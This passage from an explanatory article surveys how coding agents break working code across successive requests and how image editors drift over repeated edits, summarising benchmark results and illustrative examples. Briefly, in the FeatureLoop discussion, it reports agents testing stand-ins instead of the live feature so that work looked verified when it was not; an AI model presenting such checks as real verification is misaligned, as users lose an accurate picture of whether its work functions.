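A compromise is to carry over only the good parts of a draft. Cheng and colleagues had models outline a strategy without seeing the draft, then use it to pick out the draft's correct and useful steps. On hard science questions, one wrong draft had lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 58% to 34%, and this filtering brought it back to 58%. Asking the model to revise the draft first lowered the score further, to 27%. Filtering didn't fully restore performance for every model and task, and both methods at least doubled the computation.

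Cheng and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20b to solve the problem from scratch whenever it judged a draft wrong. With a wrong draft in the prompt, its score on one set of competition problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had reached with no draft. But it became worse at using correct drafts, which is a serious drawback when users mostly want to keep what they have.

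## New code that conflicts with earlier behaviour

A program can regress even if the model recalls every requirement and copies the old code exactly, because a few new lines can change how that code behaves.

### A check that rejects valid input

Suppose a museum averages its visitors' ratings with this Python function:

```python
def average(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

An empty list makes it fail with a message about division by zero, so the museum asks for input checks. The assistant returns this:

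```python
def average(values):
    if not isinstance(values, list):
        raise TypeError("expected a list")
    if not values:
        raise ValueError("the list is empty")
    for v in values:
        if not isinstance(v, int):
            raise TypeError("expected whole numbers")
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

| Input | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| `[3, 4]` | 3.5 | 3.5 |
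| `[]` | Confusing error | Clear error |
| `["three"]` | Confusing error | Clear error |
| `[2.5, 3.5]` | 3.0 | **Error** |
| `(3, 4)` | 3.5 | **Error** |

The museum has the clear messages it asked for, and the line that computes the average hasn't changed. But half-point ratings now cause an error, and so do ratings stored as a tuple, which is like a Python list that can't be changed.

The new checks cause no regression if they accept every input that the function used to handle correctly. If they are too strict, they break something that worked. Checks that are too loose leave some bad inputs failing as confusingly as before. But nobody wrote down which inputs the function handled correctly. A Python function accepts whatever its operations can handle, so the set of working inputs was a by-product of the original code. A model that adds checks has to work out that set or guess, and "a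 list of whole numbers" is a natural guess for ratings.

Next, the museum asks for the function to accept numbers written as text, such as "4". If the model puts the conversion after the checks, the checks reject "4" before it can be converted. If the model converts every value to a decimal at the top of the function, the whole-number check rejects all input, even `[3, 4]`, though the conversion and the check are each reasonable alone.

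Extra checks can also produce wrong results without rejecting anything. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of how LLMs repair regressions, describes a program that decodes position messages from a device. The right repair was a single check that two bytes remained before the program read a status code. The model instead added six checks around four reads. One of them skips reading the device's time if too few bytes remain, but leaves those bytes in place, so the program reads leftover bytes of the time as the status code and records a wrong position. The tests still passed because none covered an incomplete message.

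### Where 542 functions lost their behaviour

The eight-turn conversations that Ma and colleagues ran contain both of the museum's requests, input checks at turn two and numbers as text at turn three. The prompts told the models to preserve what earlier turns had established. The table gives the average share of the original tests that still passed after selected turns:

| Model | Turn 1: first version | Turn 2: input checks | Turn 3: numbers as text | Turn 7: logging and statistics | Turn 8: faster algorithm |
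|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 79.9% | 75.9% | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6% | 81.3% | 80.4% | 78.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.5% | 75.4% | 63.5% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 63.0% | 49.5% | 47.7% | 31.6% |

GPT-4o lost 17.8 points over the whole conversation, 14.3 of them at turns two and three. It lost only 0.2 points at turn six, when it turned the function into a class, although the models had to write out the complete program at every turn. Copying was easy because GPT-4o's programs averaged only 85 lines even at the end. Llama's worst turn was the last, when it was asked for a faster algorithm and began failing a third of the tests it had still been passing.

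To find the causes, four of the researchers each labelled the same 384 failing programs, comparing them with the last version that had passed:

| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New checks reject valid input | 110 | 28.6% |
| New logic contradicts old logic | 102 | 26.6% |
| Other mismatches between new and old code | 2 | 0.5% |
| Model forgets an earlier constraint or recalls it only partly | 81 | 21.1% |
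| Code outgrows the model, with syntax errors or cut-off output | 38 | 9.9% |
| Model drops old code while regenerating | 3 | 0.8% |
| First version was already wrong | 48 | 12.5% |

Conflicts between new and old code, the top three rows, make up 55.7% of the cases, compared with 21.1% for lost context. The 48 faulty first versions aren't regressions, and without them the shares are 64% and 24%. Those 48 cases are exactly an eighth of the sample, which suggests that the researchers drew equally from all eight turns. If so, the shares don't show how often each cause occurs in a whole conversation.

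The labels come from reading code, and the same code can have more than one explanation. For example, a model might add a check that rejects half points because it has lost track of what the function accepted. Still, the results of the study's remedies support the researchers' interpretation, since reminding models of earlier requirements helped less than rerunning the tests and retrying after a failure.

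The count of three omissions is probably too low, because the tests can't detect the loss of anything added after the first turn. Some of the conflicts may have been unavoidable, because every task received the same requests whether or not they suited it. For example, a function that returns the largest item in a list gives "9" for "10" and "9", because Python compares text character by character. Once the function treats them as numbers, it has to return 10, and a test that expects "9" will fail. Ma and colleagues didn't try giving all the requests at once, so the number of unavoidable conflicts is unknown.

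### Twenty requests on real projects

Tests on short functions with models from 2024 and 2025 don't show how well current agents work on real software. Cuadron and Gupta took 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. A model wrote each request from the tests that the developers had added at that point, and the researchers kept a chain only if the developers' own code passed every hidden test. The agent received each request in a new conversation, with the code as its earlier work had left it, and was never told whether that work had passed. Tests that a later request made obsolete no longer counted.

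The study tested ten agents, with eight attempts per chain. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every test. It counts as having a regression if a previously passing test failed at any point, even if the agent later fixed the problem.

| Model | Requests completed within chains | Chains completed | Chains with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
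| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.5% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 51.1% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 50.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 45.2% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 42.4% |

The regression rates look high because they accumulate over 20 requests. If the risk were the same for every request and independent of the others, Opus 5.5 would break something in about 1.3% of requests and Opus 4.8 in about 2.7%.

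Agents completed about 95% of the requests when each one started from correct code. At that rate, they would complete only about 36% of 20-request chains without a failure, and they reached 39% under strict scoring. So the low scores on chains don't by themselves show that agents have more trouble with their own code than with other people's.

Cuadron and Gupta separately tested whether agents do worse when they build on their own code. They gave agents the same request on top of the developers' code and on top of the agent's own code, after confirming that both versions passed their tests. Success rates differed by about one point on average, so the agent's code, when correct, was about as good a base as the developers' code.

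When earlier requests were still failing, the next one was more likely to fail too:

| Model | On the agent's verified code | One earlier request failing | Two failing | Three or more failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.9% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.0% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.8% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

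Some of this decline occurs because hard requests tend to follow one another in the same project. To account for this, the researchers also had agents start from the developers' correct code when attempting requests that came right after a mistake. Those attempts failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often, so the unrepaired mistakes caused much of the decline.

For nine of the ten models, the most common cause of failure was breaking existing behaviour unrelated to the request. The agents usually tested their work before submitting it, but work that passed their own tests was barely less likely to contain a mistake. An agent's tests for a new feature often don't cover the old features beside it.

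### One line of feedback

Cuadron and Gupta then told agents after each failed request that verification had failed, without giving details, and allowed one repair. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Without the message, agents repaired 8–30% of newly broken tests during the next request, compared with 28–60% with it. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than on code that had been correct all along. Restarting from the same broken code without the message didn't help.

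The share of chains with a regression also rose, by 3 to 9 points. When an agent's only information is that something is wrong, it has to search for the fault and may change working code. Each repair is also another edit that could break something. Agents still completed more chains because ordinary completion depends on the final code, and they often repaired what they had broken.

Detailed feedback helped more than extra attempts. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired 30% of their mistakes after one rejection without details and 54–59% after eight. Telling them once which tests failed helped about as much as three rejections without details, so "half-point ratings now cause an error" is a much better correction than "it's still broken".

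When the researchers rejected correct work at random, the work still passed after about 98% of the needless repairs. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points, but rejecting half of them wiped out most of the gain.

### Whether newer models break less

Within a model family, newer versions cause regressions less often. Anthropic released Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 between May and September 2026, and the share of chains with a regression fell from 42.4% to 28.1% to 22.9%. Opus 5.5 completed more requests and so had more working features to break, which means the improvement per feature was larger than the drop in these percentages.

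In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) found a similar fall on a single project, a framework that compiles calculations on large arrays of numbers into fast code. They gave agents 199 tasks, nearly all of them new features, and then ran the project's existing tests, which compare results on random inputs with a trusted reference. Claude Opus 4.6 broke existing tests in 27% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 16%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because agents were told not to run the tests. Developers normally let agents run them, and the agents could then have repaired many of the breaks before finishing. In 19 runs, GPT-5.5's code passed every test the agent had written but failed an existing one.

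Agents with similar overall ability can still differ in how much they break. Fable 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash both completed about 51% of the chains, but 40.5% of Fable 5's had a regression, compared with 30.1% of GLM-5.3-Flash's. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar pairs. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks in which a simulated user adds requirements over several stages and reports failures. In one task, the user wants a drawing program to create connected shapes and later asks for the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash both finished 70.5% of the tasks. V4 repaired about twice the share of failed stages that V4.1 did, but V4.1 kept more of its working features. Grok 4.6 had the highest repair rate of the 12 models but kept the smallest share of its working features.

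Across all 12 models, 11.4% of the requirements that had passed failed at some later check. Because the checks run over several stages, this isn't a per-turn rate and can't be compared directly with the 31% that research agents broke in one revision. After a failure, the user could send up to two reports per stage, but only 15.4% of failed stages became fully correct. When an agent repaired a single requirement, another was still unmet 20.9% of the time, either because the agent had never finished it or because a later edit had broken it.

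Feng and colleagues also inspected every failed run. In 75.3% of them, the agent either had not tried the feature as a user would or had tested a stand-in. In one case, an internal merging routine passed the agent's test while the live service kept using the old code.

The study also suggests that receiving everything at once is not always a model's best case. Agents in FeatureLoop finished 40.3% of tasks when they had the complete specification from the start, 51.6% when requests arrived in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures. But *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* found that splitting a task lowered scores. In FeatureLoop, agents that received requests in stages had a working program to extend and a new session for each request, while agents with the full specification had only one session. Failure on a full specification may therefore be weak evidence of what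 an agent could achieve in stages.

### Revised requirements and early design choices

When a request replaces an earlier requirement, the agent must find and change every piece of code that relied on the old one. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds, each with at least one correction and one request that conflicts with an earlier one. The agent works in one continuous session, and after each round the tests cover every requirement still in force. In the early rounds, agents passed 43.2% of rounds that only added something, 31.9% of rounds with corrections, and 25.0% of rounds with conflicts. Mid-ranked agents often left the old behaviour in place after the user had replaced it. This is the opposite of a regression, and telling an agent only to change as little as possible would make it more likely.

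Regressions appeared mainly among the strongest agents, because the weaker ones failed before they had built much that could break. More than half of the weaker agents' failures came in the first fifth of the rounds, compared with 14.4% for the strongest. So the share of failures that are regressions can rise as models improve, even if the models break less working code.

A run ends at its first failed round, so one failure forfeits the credit for every later round. In the benchmark's main result, Opus 4.7 passed 76.7% of rounds when each started from a correct reference program, but earned only 54.0% of the credit when it had to continue from its own work, even with the best of four attempts counting. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the state of the agent's code. But an agent that passed each round of a nine-round task independently with a probability of 0.767 would earn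 only about a third of the credit in a single attempt. The gap could therefore arise even if the agent's code were no harder to extend than the reference.

Early design choices can make later breaks more likely. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents write programs from scratch and extend them over three to eight stages. In one problem, the program first searches Python files, then also JavaScript and C++, and later Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes the Python rules directly into its main function has to rework that function each time languages are added, while one that keeps each language's rules separate can leave the old code mostly unchanged.

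None of the 15 models solved any of the 36 problems completely. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the 196 stages. When the researchers left out the tests carried over from earlier stages, it passed 28.1% of stages. The difference overstates the regressions, because a feature that never worked also fails its old tests at every later stage. Newer versions didn't always do better. For example, Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 passed 9.2%, 9.7% and 8.2% of stages.

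The code also became harder to maintain. Orlanski and colleagues found that the share of a program's branching logic in its most complicated functions rose in 77% of runs, and the average number of complicated functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. The share of branching logic in such functions also rose in 53% of 473 human-written projects, but more slowly. The comparison is rough because one stage of the benchmark adds far more code than a typical human commit.

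The study doesn't establish that tangled code causes regressions, though this seems plausible because an edit to a function that does many things can affect all of them. When the prompt warned against verbose and over-complicated code, GPT-5.5's programs were much cleaner but passed every test at only 9.2% of stages, down from 14.8%. They also continued to get worse from stage to stage. The benchmark may have too few stages for cleaner code to help, or the warnings may have distracted the model from the task.

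### Models that correct themselves

In all these studies the user keeps adding or changing requirements. When a model instead revises its work toward a fixed specification, no new requirement can conflict with an old one. Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) works this way. The model writes an answer, criticises it, and rewrites it using the criticism, repeating as needed. The method needs no extra training or outside feedback.

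The method suits stylistic changes, such as making code more readable, but is less reliable when a program has to be correct. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* tested it on LiveCodeBench programming problems and found that it often lowered the share of correct programs. The critic reported flaws in code that had none, and the model introduced real bugs while fixing them. This happened even when the same model wrote and reviewed the code. Smaller critics, meant to save money, made the problem worse and raised the total cost by prompting unnecessary rounds.

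The effect of self-criticism depends on how many of the first drafts are correct. Suppose that in each round a model breaks 7.5% of the correct programs and repairs 20% of the wrong ones. If 80 of 100 programs are correct at first, one round breaks six and repairs four, so the score falls to 78. If only 60 are correct, one round breaks 4.5 on average and repairs eight, so the score rises to 63.5. If these rates stay constant, the formula that Yang and colleagues derived shows that the score settles at 0.2/(0.075 + 0.2), or about 73%, wherever it starts. A method that helps a weak model can therefore hurt a strong one unless the criticism improves as well.

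Even recent models are poor critics of finished code. In the BOBA experiments, Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review pairs of programs for the same request, one correct and one wrong. The reviewers could write and run tests. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs. The GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of the wrong programs and 58% of the correct ones, so it barely distinguished between them. A reviewer would probably do better on first drafts, because the wrong programs in this experiment had already been tested and submitted, which made them hard cases.

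Running the program gives the model information it doesn't otherwise have. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models the error messages from their failed programs and allowed up to five attempts on two sets of short problems. This self-repair improved results in every case. Part of the advantage comes from the design, since the score can't fall if only failing programs go back for repair and passing ones are left alone. Self-criticism lacks this protection because the model chooses which programs to change and often chooses wrongly.

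Tests protect only the behaviour they cover. The position decoder passed its tests after the model had added a harmful check, and a repair loop would have stopped there too. While repairing a failing program, the model can also break behaviour that already worked.

An invented flaw may also cause more regressions than a random rejection because it is specific. Random rejections rarely led the agents in BOBA to break correct work. An agent that knows only that a check failed can rerun its tests, find nothing wrong and leave the code alone. In Self-Refine, the criticism describes a supposed defect for the model to remove. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a possible explanation.

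*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four sets of programming problems, with up to ten rounds of repair. Even with feedback from tests, the first repair attempt produced 53% of the total improvement. In about 38% of the cases that never recovered, the model produced the same wrong program in all ten attempts. When the model could also see its earlier attempts, that share was about 49%, and on the hardest problems seeing them lowered results by 7.5 points. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that wrong drafts pull later answers toward them.

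The best predictor of recovery was whether the model could already solve the problem. A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. In such cases the model could instead write several programs independently and keep one that passes the tests. That works for a self-contained programming problem, but a user who has spent ten turns shaping a program can't discard it so easily.

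## How images drift over successive edits

Most image editors redraw the whole picture for every request, whereas a coding agent can correct one line and leave the rest of a file alone. Parts of the picture that the user didn't mention therefore come back slightly different, and the image drifts as these differences add up over several turns.

### How an editor makes the next image

When the librarian asks for a new date on the poster, a typical editor works in three steps:

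1. An encoder compresses the current poster into a latent, a much smaller grid of numbers.
2. An editing network starts from random noise and removes it bit by bit, guided by the latent and the request, until it has a new latent.
3. A decoder turns the new latent back into pixels.

The encoder and decoder together form a variational autoencoder (VAE), which discards a lot of information. A block of 8 by 8 pixels has 192 colour values, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 compresses to 4 numbers and the newer FLUX.2 to 32 (Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues, *Déjà-VAE*, 2026). The decoder has to fill in whatever the encoder left out.

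The cello goes through all three steps along with the date, and the next turn starts from the new poster. If the cello has picked up a smudge, the editor can't identify it as an error, so an instruction to keep everything else the same preserves the smudge too.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, split the error into two parts. Let z be the latent at the start of a turn, G(z) the editing network's output when the request is to change nothing, and E(D(·)) a round trip through the decoder and back through the encoder. Then:

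total error = [G(z) − z] + [E(D(G(z))) − G(z)]

The first bracket is the editing network's error, and the second is the round-trip error. Both would be zero for a perfect editor.

### Encoding and decoding again and again

Almog, Shamir and Fried (2025), in *REED-VAE*, attributed the drift to encoding and decoding the image at each edit. They repeatedly encoded and decoded images with a Stable Diffusion VAE, without editing them, and clear artefacts appeared after 5 to 10 cycles. A photograph of a tiger turned bluer and lost most of the tiger's fur and the surrounding grass.

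Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion with newer editors. They ran FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3 for ten rounds, once with only the editing network and once with only the VAE. The editing network caused most of the drift in broad features such as colour, tone and layout. The VAE's error was steadier and mattered more in fine detail. Skipping the VAE round trips preserved texture better, but the colours still shifted.

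Libman and colleagues then corrected each source of error separately. They asked FLUX.2 ten times to change nothing and measured the result with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, on which identical images score 0:

| What they corrected | Difference from the original after ten turns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.41 |
| Encoding and decoding error only | 0.35 |
| The editing network's drift only | 0.32 |
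| Both | 0.16 |

After 50 turns, correcting only one source of drift did little to help. The difference was 0.73 with no correction, 0.71 with only the VAE corrected, and 0.76 with only the network's drift corrected. Correcting both kept the images nearly intact. The network correction resets small changes to their values from the previous turn, so if a VAE round trip has already distorted those values, it restores the distortion.

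The relative size of the two errors also depends on the editor. For Paint-by-Example, an older editor, correcting the VAE alone cut the difference after 25 rounds from 0.71 to 0.38, and correcting both errors cut it to 0.23. For InstructPix2Pix, correcting the VAE alone cut it only from 0.77 to 0.61, and correcting both cut it to 0.32. The two earlier studies may therefore disagree partly because they used different models.

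A system can avoid the round trips by passing the latent straight to the next turn. But Almog and colleagues point out that the user then can't retouch the picture in ordinary software or switch to an editor with a different kind of latent. The network's own drift also remains, and FLUX.2 still scored 0.34 after ten turns with this method.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Images may drift because the editing network is working on pictures unlike those it learned from. Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, point out that developers train editors on clean source images, whereas in a conversation the editor receives its own earlier output. The small errors in each output make the editor perform a little worse on the next edit, which adds more errors. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

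Commercial editors drift too. When Wang and colleagues asked for no change ten times in a row, the average LPIPS difference was 0.59–0.66 for Seedream 4.0 and 0.69–0.82 for Qwen Image 2.0, depending on the type of picture. These tests can't separate exposure bias from the VAE's errors, because outsiders can't run the editors' parts separately. Training an editor on its own outputs greatly reduces the damage, which is better evidence for exposure bias.

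Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026), in *ACEdit*, found that existing editors can maintain image quality over long sequences of edits that repeatedly replace both the subject and the background. They attribute this to the editor generating new content rather than preserving old details. Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026), in *Banana100*, similarly observed that newly added objects sometimes looked clean against an increasingly noisy background.

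The damage therefore seems to carry over mainly in the content the editor tries to keep. This is a problem for small corrections like the librarian's, where nearly all of the image has to stay the same.

### Attributes that change together

Some unrequested changes come from the request itself. In one of Dorfman and colleagues' examples, the user asked for a knitted texture on a teddy bear, and FLUX.2 also applied it to a nearby rocking horse. In another, sunglasses added in an earlier edit disappeared after the request "Make the hiker smile." The same thing happened with their own, more stable version of the editor, so reducing drift doesn't solve this problem.

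A likely reason is that the editor doesn't store colour, texture and identity as separate settings. Redrawing a face with a smile means redrawing everything on it, including the sunglasses. In the same way, asking for navy instead of green on the poster could also change the grain of the background or the shape of the letters.

Some of these linked changes are correct. If the user moves a scene from noon to dusk, the shadows should change too. So a grader has to decide which changes the request implies, as with the "more festive" poster.

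Image-editing models can also beautify a picture when the user hasn't asked for it. *EdiVal-Agent* found that GPT-Image-1 tended to do this. After three edits, its images scored 2.18 points above the originals on a model of human aesthetic preference, compared with a difference of 0.15 for GPT-Image-1.5. Such changes would raise the score on a measure that rewards attractive pictures, even if the user wanted the rest of the photograph left as it was.

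### Failed edits, unrequested changes and declining quality

A user can lose three different things over a series of edits:

- **The requested edit fails.** The librarian asks for 12 June and still gets 12 July.
- **An earlier edit or an untouched object changes.** The date is right, but the cello has gone.
- **The whole picture declines.** Everything is in place, but the green is muddy and grainy.

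A missing cello is a regression in the strict sense, while a muddier green is one only under the ISTQB's broader definition.

An editor can keep most of what a user adds to a picture and still fail to restore the original when those additions are removed. Libman and colleagues built PasteBench, in which a program pastes ten objects into a photograph one at a time. The editor blends each one in, then removes them all in reverse order. As with the paired edits in the delegation study, the final picture should match the original. With unmodified FLUX.2, an average of 8.65 of the ten objects were recognisable at the halfway point, so the editor had mostly kept what the user added. But after the removals, the pictures differed from the originals by 0.61 on LPIPS.

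Dorfman and colleagues found an even wider gap when they made ten local edits to each of 252 photographs. On a scale of 1 to 5, one version of FLUX.2 scored 3.10 for following instructions and 1.08 for keeping everything else the same.

### Eight edits in a row

*MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MTEdit-Bench, a benchmark that scores all three kinds of loss. Its main part has 100 sequences of eight edits, with each edit starting from the previous output. At every turn, a vision-language model (one that reads both images and text) scores instruction following and content consistency from 0 to 10. For instruction following, it compares the images before and after the edit. For content consistency, it compares the current image with the original, taking into account every instruction so far. Two automatic quality measures supply a third score from 0 to 5.

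| Editor | Instruction following, turns 1 → 4 → 8 | Content consistency, turns 1 → 4 → 8 | Image quality, turns 1 → 4 → 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.75 → 9.53 → 8.83 | 9.79 → 9.06 → 7.51 | 4.17 → 4.19 → 4.05 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.65 → 9.31 → 7.99 | 9.58 → 8.53 → 6.80 | 4.19 → 4.20 → 4.20 |
| GPT Image 2 | 9.02 → 8.62 → 7.11 | 8.72 → 7.82 → 5.81 | 4.22 → 4.20 → 4.17 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 9.30 → 8.31 → 6.87 | 9.43 → 7.51 → 5.56 | 4.12 → 4.16 → 4.05 |
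| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 9.09 → 8.06 → 6.07 | 9.19 → 7.53 → 5.43 | 4.15 → 4.20 → 4.12 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.73 → 9.34 → 6.38 | 9.60 → 7.69 → 4.52 | 4.27 → 4.19 → 3.75 |
| BAGEL | 8.69 → 4.57 → 1.60 | 9.14 → 5.55 → 1.68 | 3.99 → 3.71 → 3.06 |

Consistency fell further than instruction following for every editor in the table, but the scoring rule makes both curves steeper. If either score drops below 6, the sequence counts as failed and both scores are set to zero on every later turn, on the reasoning that later edits build on a picture that is already wrong. The failing turn keeps its actual scores, and the quality score is never set to zero.

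Suppose an editor is as reliable at turn 8 as at turn 1. On each turn, it scores 9 in 95% of the surviving sequences and 4 in the other 5%, which then fail and score 0 on every later turn. Its average would be 8.75 at turn 1, 7.5 at turn 4 and 6.1 at turn 8. Without the zeros, the average would stay at 8.75.

The rule doesn't explain all of the decline. A failed sequence scores zero on both measures and no score can exceed 10, so Nano Banana Pro's average of 8.83 for instruction following at turn 8 means that at most about 12% of its sequences had failed by then. Even if 12% had failed, the remaining sequences would average about 8.5 for consistency, down from 9.79 at turn 1. The same calculation for Seedream gives at most 7.1, down from 9.60.

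The zeros also make the instruction-following score depend on consistency. An editor that carries out every request but damages the background loses instruction-following points once its consistency falls below 6. The table therefore can't show how much of the fall in instruction following came from failed edits.

Image quality barely changed for most of the editors, but that result may be too optimistic. While building their training data, Chen and colleagues ran three of the same editors on 5,000 other eight-turn sequences. On the same quality measure, Nano Banana 2 fell from 4.32 to 3.70, GPT Image 2 from 4.28 to 3.83, and Seedream 5.0 Lite from 4.30 to 3.51. These sequences used different pictures and requests, and the paper doesn't explain why the results differ.

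Human raters ranked the editors in much the same order as MTEdit-Bench, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.92 for the three scores. This supports comparisons between editors but is weaker evidence that the judge is right about any one picture.

### Requirements that must persist

In another part of MTEdit-Bench, a requirement from an early turn must hold for everything that follows. For example, the user may ask for a silver material once and expect later additions to have it too. An editor can break the requirement in a new object even if it preserves the old ones. This part has 50 four-turn sequences and tests only editors that can use earlier turns. The judge sees all the instructions and pictures.

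| Editor | Instruction following, turns 1 → 4 | Content consistency, turns 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.88 → 8.68 | 9.88 → 9.18 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.02 → 8.02 | 9.28 → 7.78 |
| GPT Image 2 | 9.36 → 7.82 | 9.36 → 7.72 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 8.70 → 7.64 | 9.04 → 7.46 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 9.64 → 5.82 | 9.46 → 5.68 |
| BAGEL | 7.90 → 3.00 | 8.98 → 3.90 |

All six editors scored lower for instruction following at turn 4 here than at turn 4 of the eight-edit sequences. Nano Banana Pro, for example, scored 8.02 here and 9.53 in the eight-edit sequences. Some of that gap already existed at turn 1, before anything had to persist, when Nano Banana Pro scored only 9.02. The rule about zeros also applies here.

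Seedream did best of the commercial editors on this test and worst on the eight-edit one. Its weakness seems to be image degradation over many turns rather than forgetting what the user said, but this is tentative because there were only 50 sequences and the tests used different pictures.

### Three turns, with and without the conversation

*EdiVal-Agent* tested 16 editors on 572 photographs, with three edits each. Some editors can see the earlier requests and pictures, while others see only the latest picture and the current request. An edit counts towards the success rate below only if every edit before it also succeeded:

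| Editor | Sees the conversation | Success, turn 1 | Success, turn 3 | Consistency, turn 1 | Consistency, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.0 | No | 75.9% | 41.6% | 92.5 | 85.9 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | Yes | 75.2% | 40.1% | 94.5 | 88.5 |
| FLUX.2-max | No | 75.6% | 39.4% | 92.9 | 85.8 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Yes | 73.9% | 38.6% | 93.5 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 68.1% | 28.4% | 90.6 | 80.9 |
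| Qwen-Image-Edit | No | 72.9% | 22.6% | 84.2 | 78.0 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext-dev | No | 60.0% | 16.6% | 95.3 | 90.2 |

Access to the conversation gave no clear advantage. Seedream 4.0 and FLUX.2-max did about as well without it as GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana 2 did with it. But the models differ in many other ways, and they had little need for the conversation because these requests made sense without the earlier ones.

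The strong editors' success rates fall mostly because every edit in a sequence has to succeed. At a constant success rate of 75.9% per edit, Seedream 4.0 would have completed three in a row 43.8% of the time, close to its actual 41.6%. By the same calculation, Qwen-Image-Edit would have reached 38.7%, but it reached only 22.6%, so it got worse at following requests as it edited its own output. The paper attributes this to exposure bias.

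FLUX.1-Kontext-dev had the highest consistency of all 16 editors but one of the lower success rates. An editor that returned the picture unchanged would get a perfect consistency score, so that score means little without the success rate.

*EdiVal-Agent*'s consistency score also covers only the background and the objects that no request has touched, and the success rate checks each edit only when it happens. If turn 1 paints a red ball green and turn 3 mistakenly turns it red again, neither score records the loss.

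### Ten turns, and pictures that collapse

Zhao and colleagues made LME-Bench to test longer conversations. Each of its 100 sessions has ten edits, six to particular objects and four to the whole picture, such as a new style or a change of lighting. GPT-4o judges every turn. A session succeeds up to a given turn if every edit so far followed the request and stayed consistent with the previous picture. Once GPT-4o finds visible degradation on two turns in a row, the session counts as collapsed from then on.

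| Editor | Success by turn 5 | Success by turn 10 | Collapse by turn 5 | Collapse by turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 98% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 100% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Nano Banana | 66% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 57% | 15% | 16% | 61% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base | 52% | 12% | 1% | 25% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 43% | 3% | 10% | 55% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 48% | 1% | 35% | 69% |

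The success rate of OpenAI's image editors rose from 1% with GPT-Image-1 in 2025 to 96% with GPT-Image-2 in 2026. Short tests can miss such differences. For example, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511's success rate fell from 98% at turn 3 to 3% at turn 10.

The two rates also separate failed edits from decay. Nano Banana never collapsed, and most of its failures were early whole-image edits that it didn't carry out properly. FLUX.2-klein-base failed in 88% of sessions but collapsed in 25%, so most of its failed sessions had no lasting visible damage.

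GPT-Image-2 scores 96% on LME-Bench but only 5.81 out of 10 for consistency at turn 8 of MTEdit-Bench. The most likely reason is that LME-Bench's judge compares each picture with the one before, while MTEdit-Bench's judge compares it with the original. If a poster's green gets slightly muddier every turn, each step can pass even though the final colour is plainly wrong. Dorfman and colleagues add that once a session has changed the style of the whole picture, a grader can no longer find unrequested changes by comparing it with the source, so their own ten-turn test uses only local edits.

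### A hundred copies of one picture

Tang and colleagues told Nano Banana Pro to make an exact replica of a picture, with no edits, and then had it copy each new replica for 100 steps. Including variations on this task and some runs that added objects, they made 28,000 images from 13 starting pictures, which cost over $4,000.

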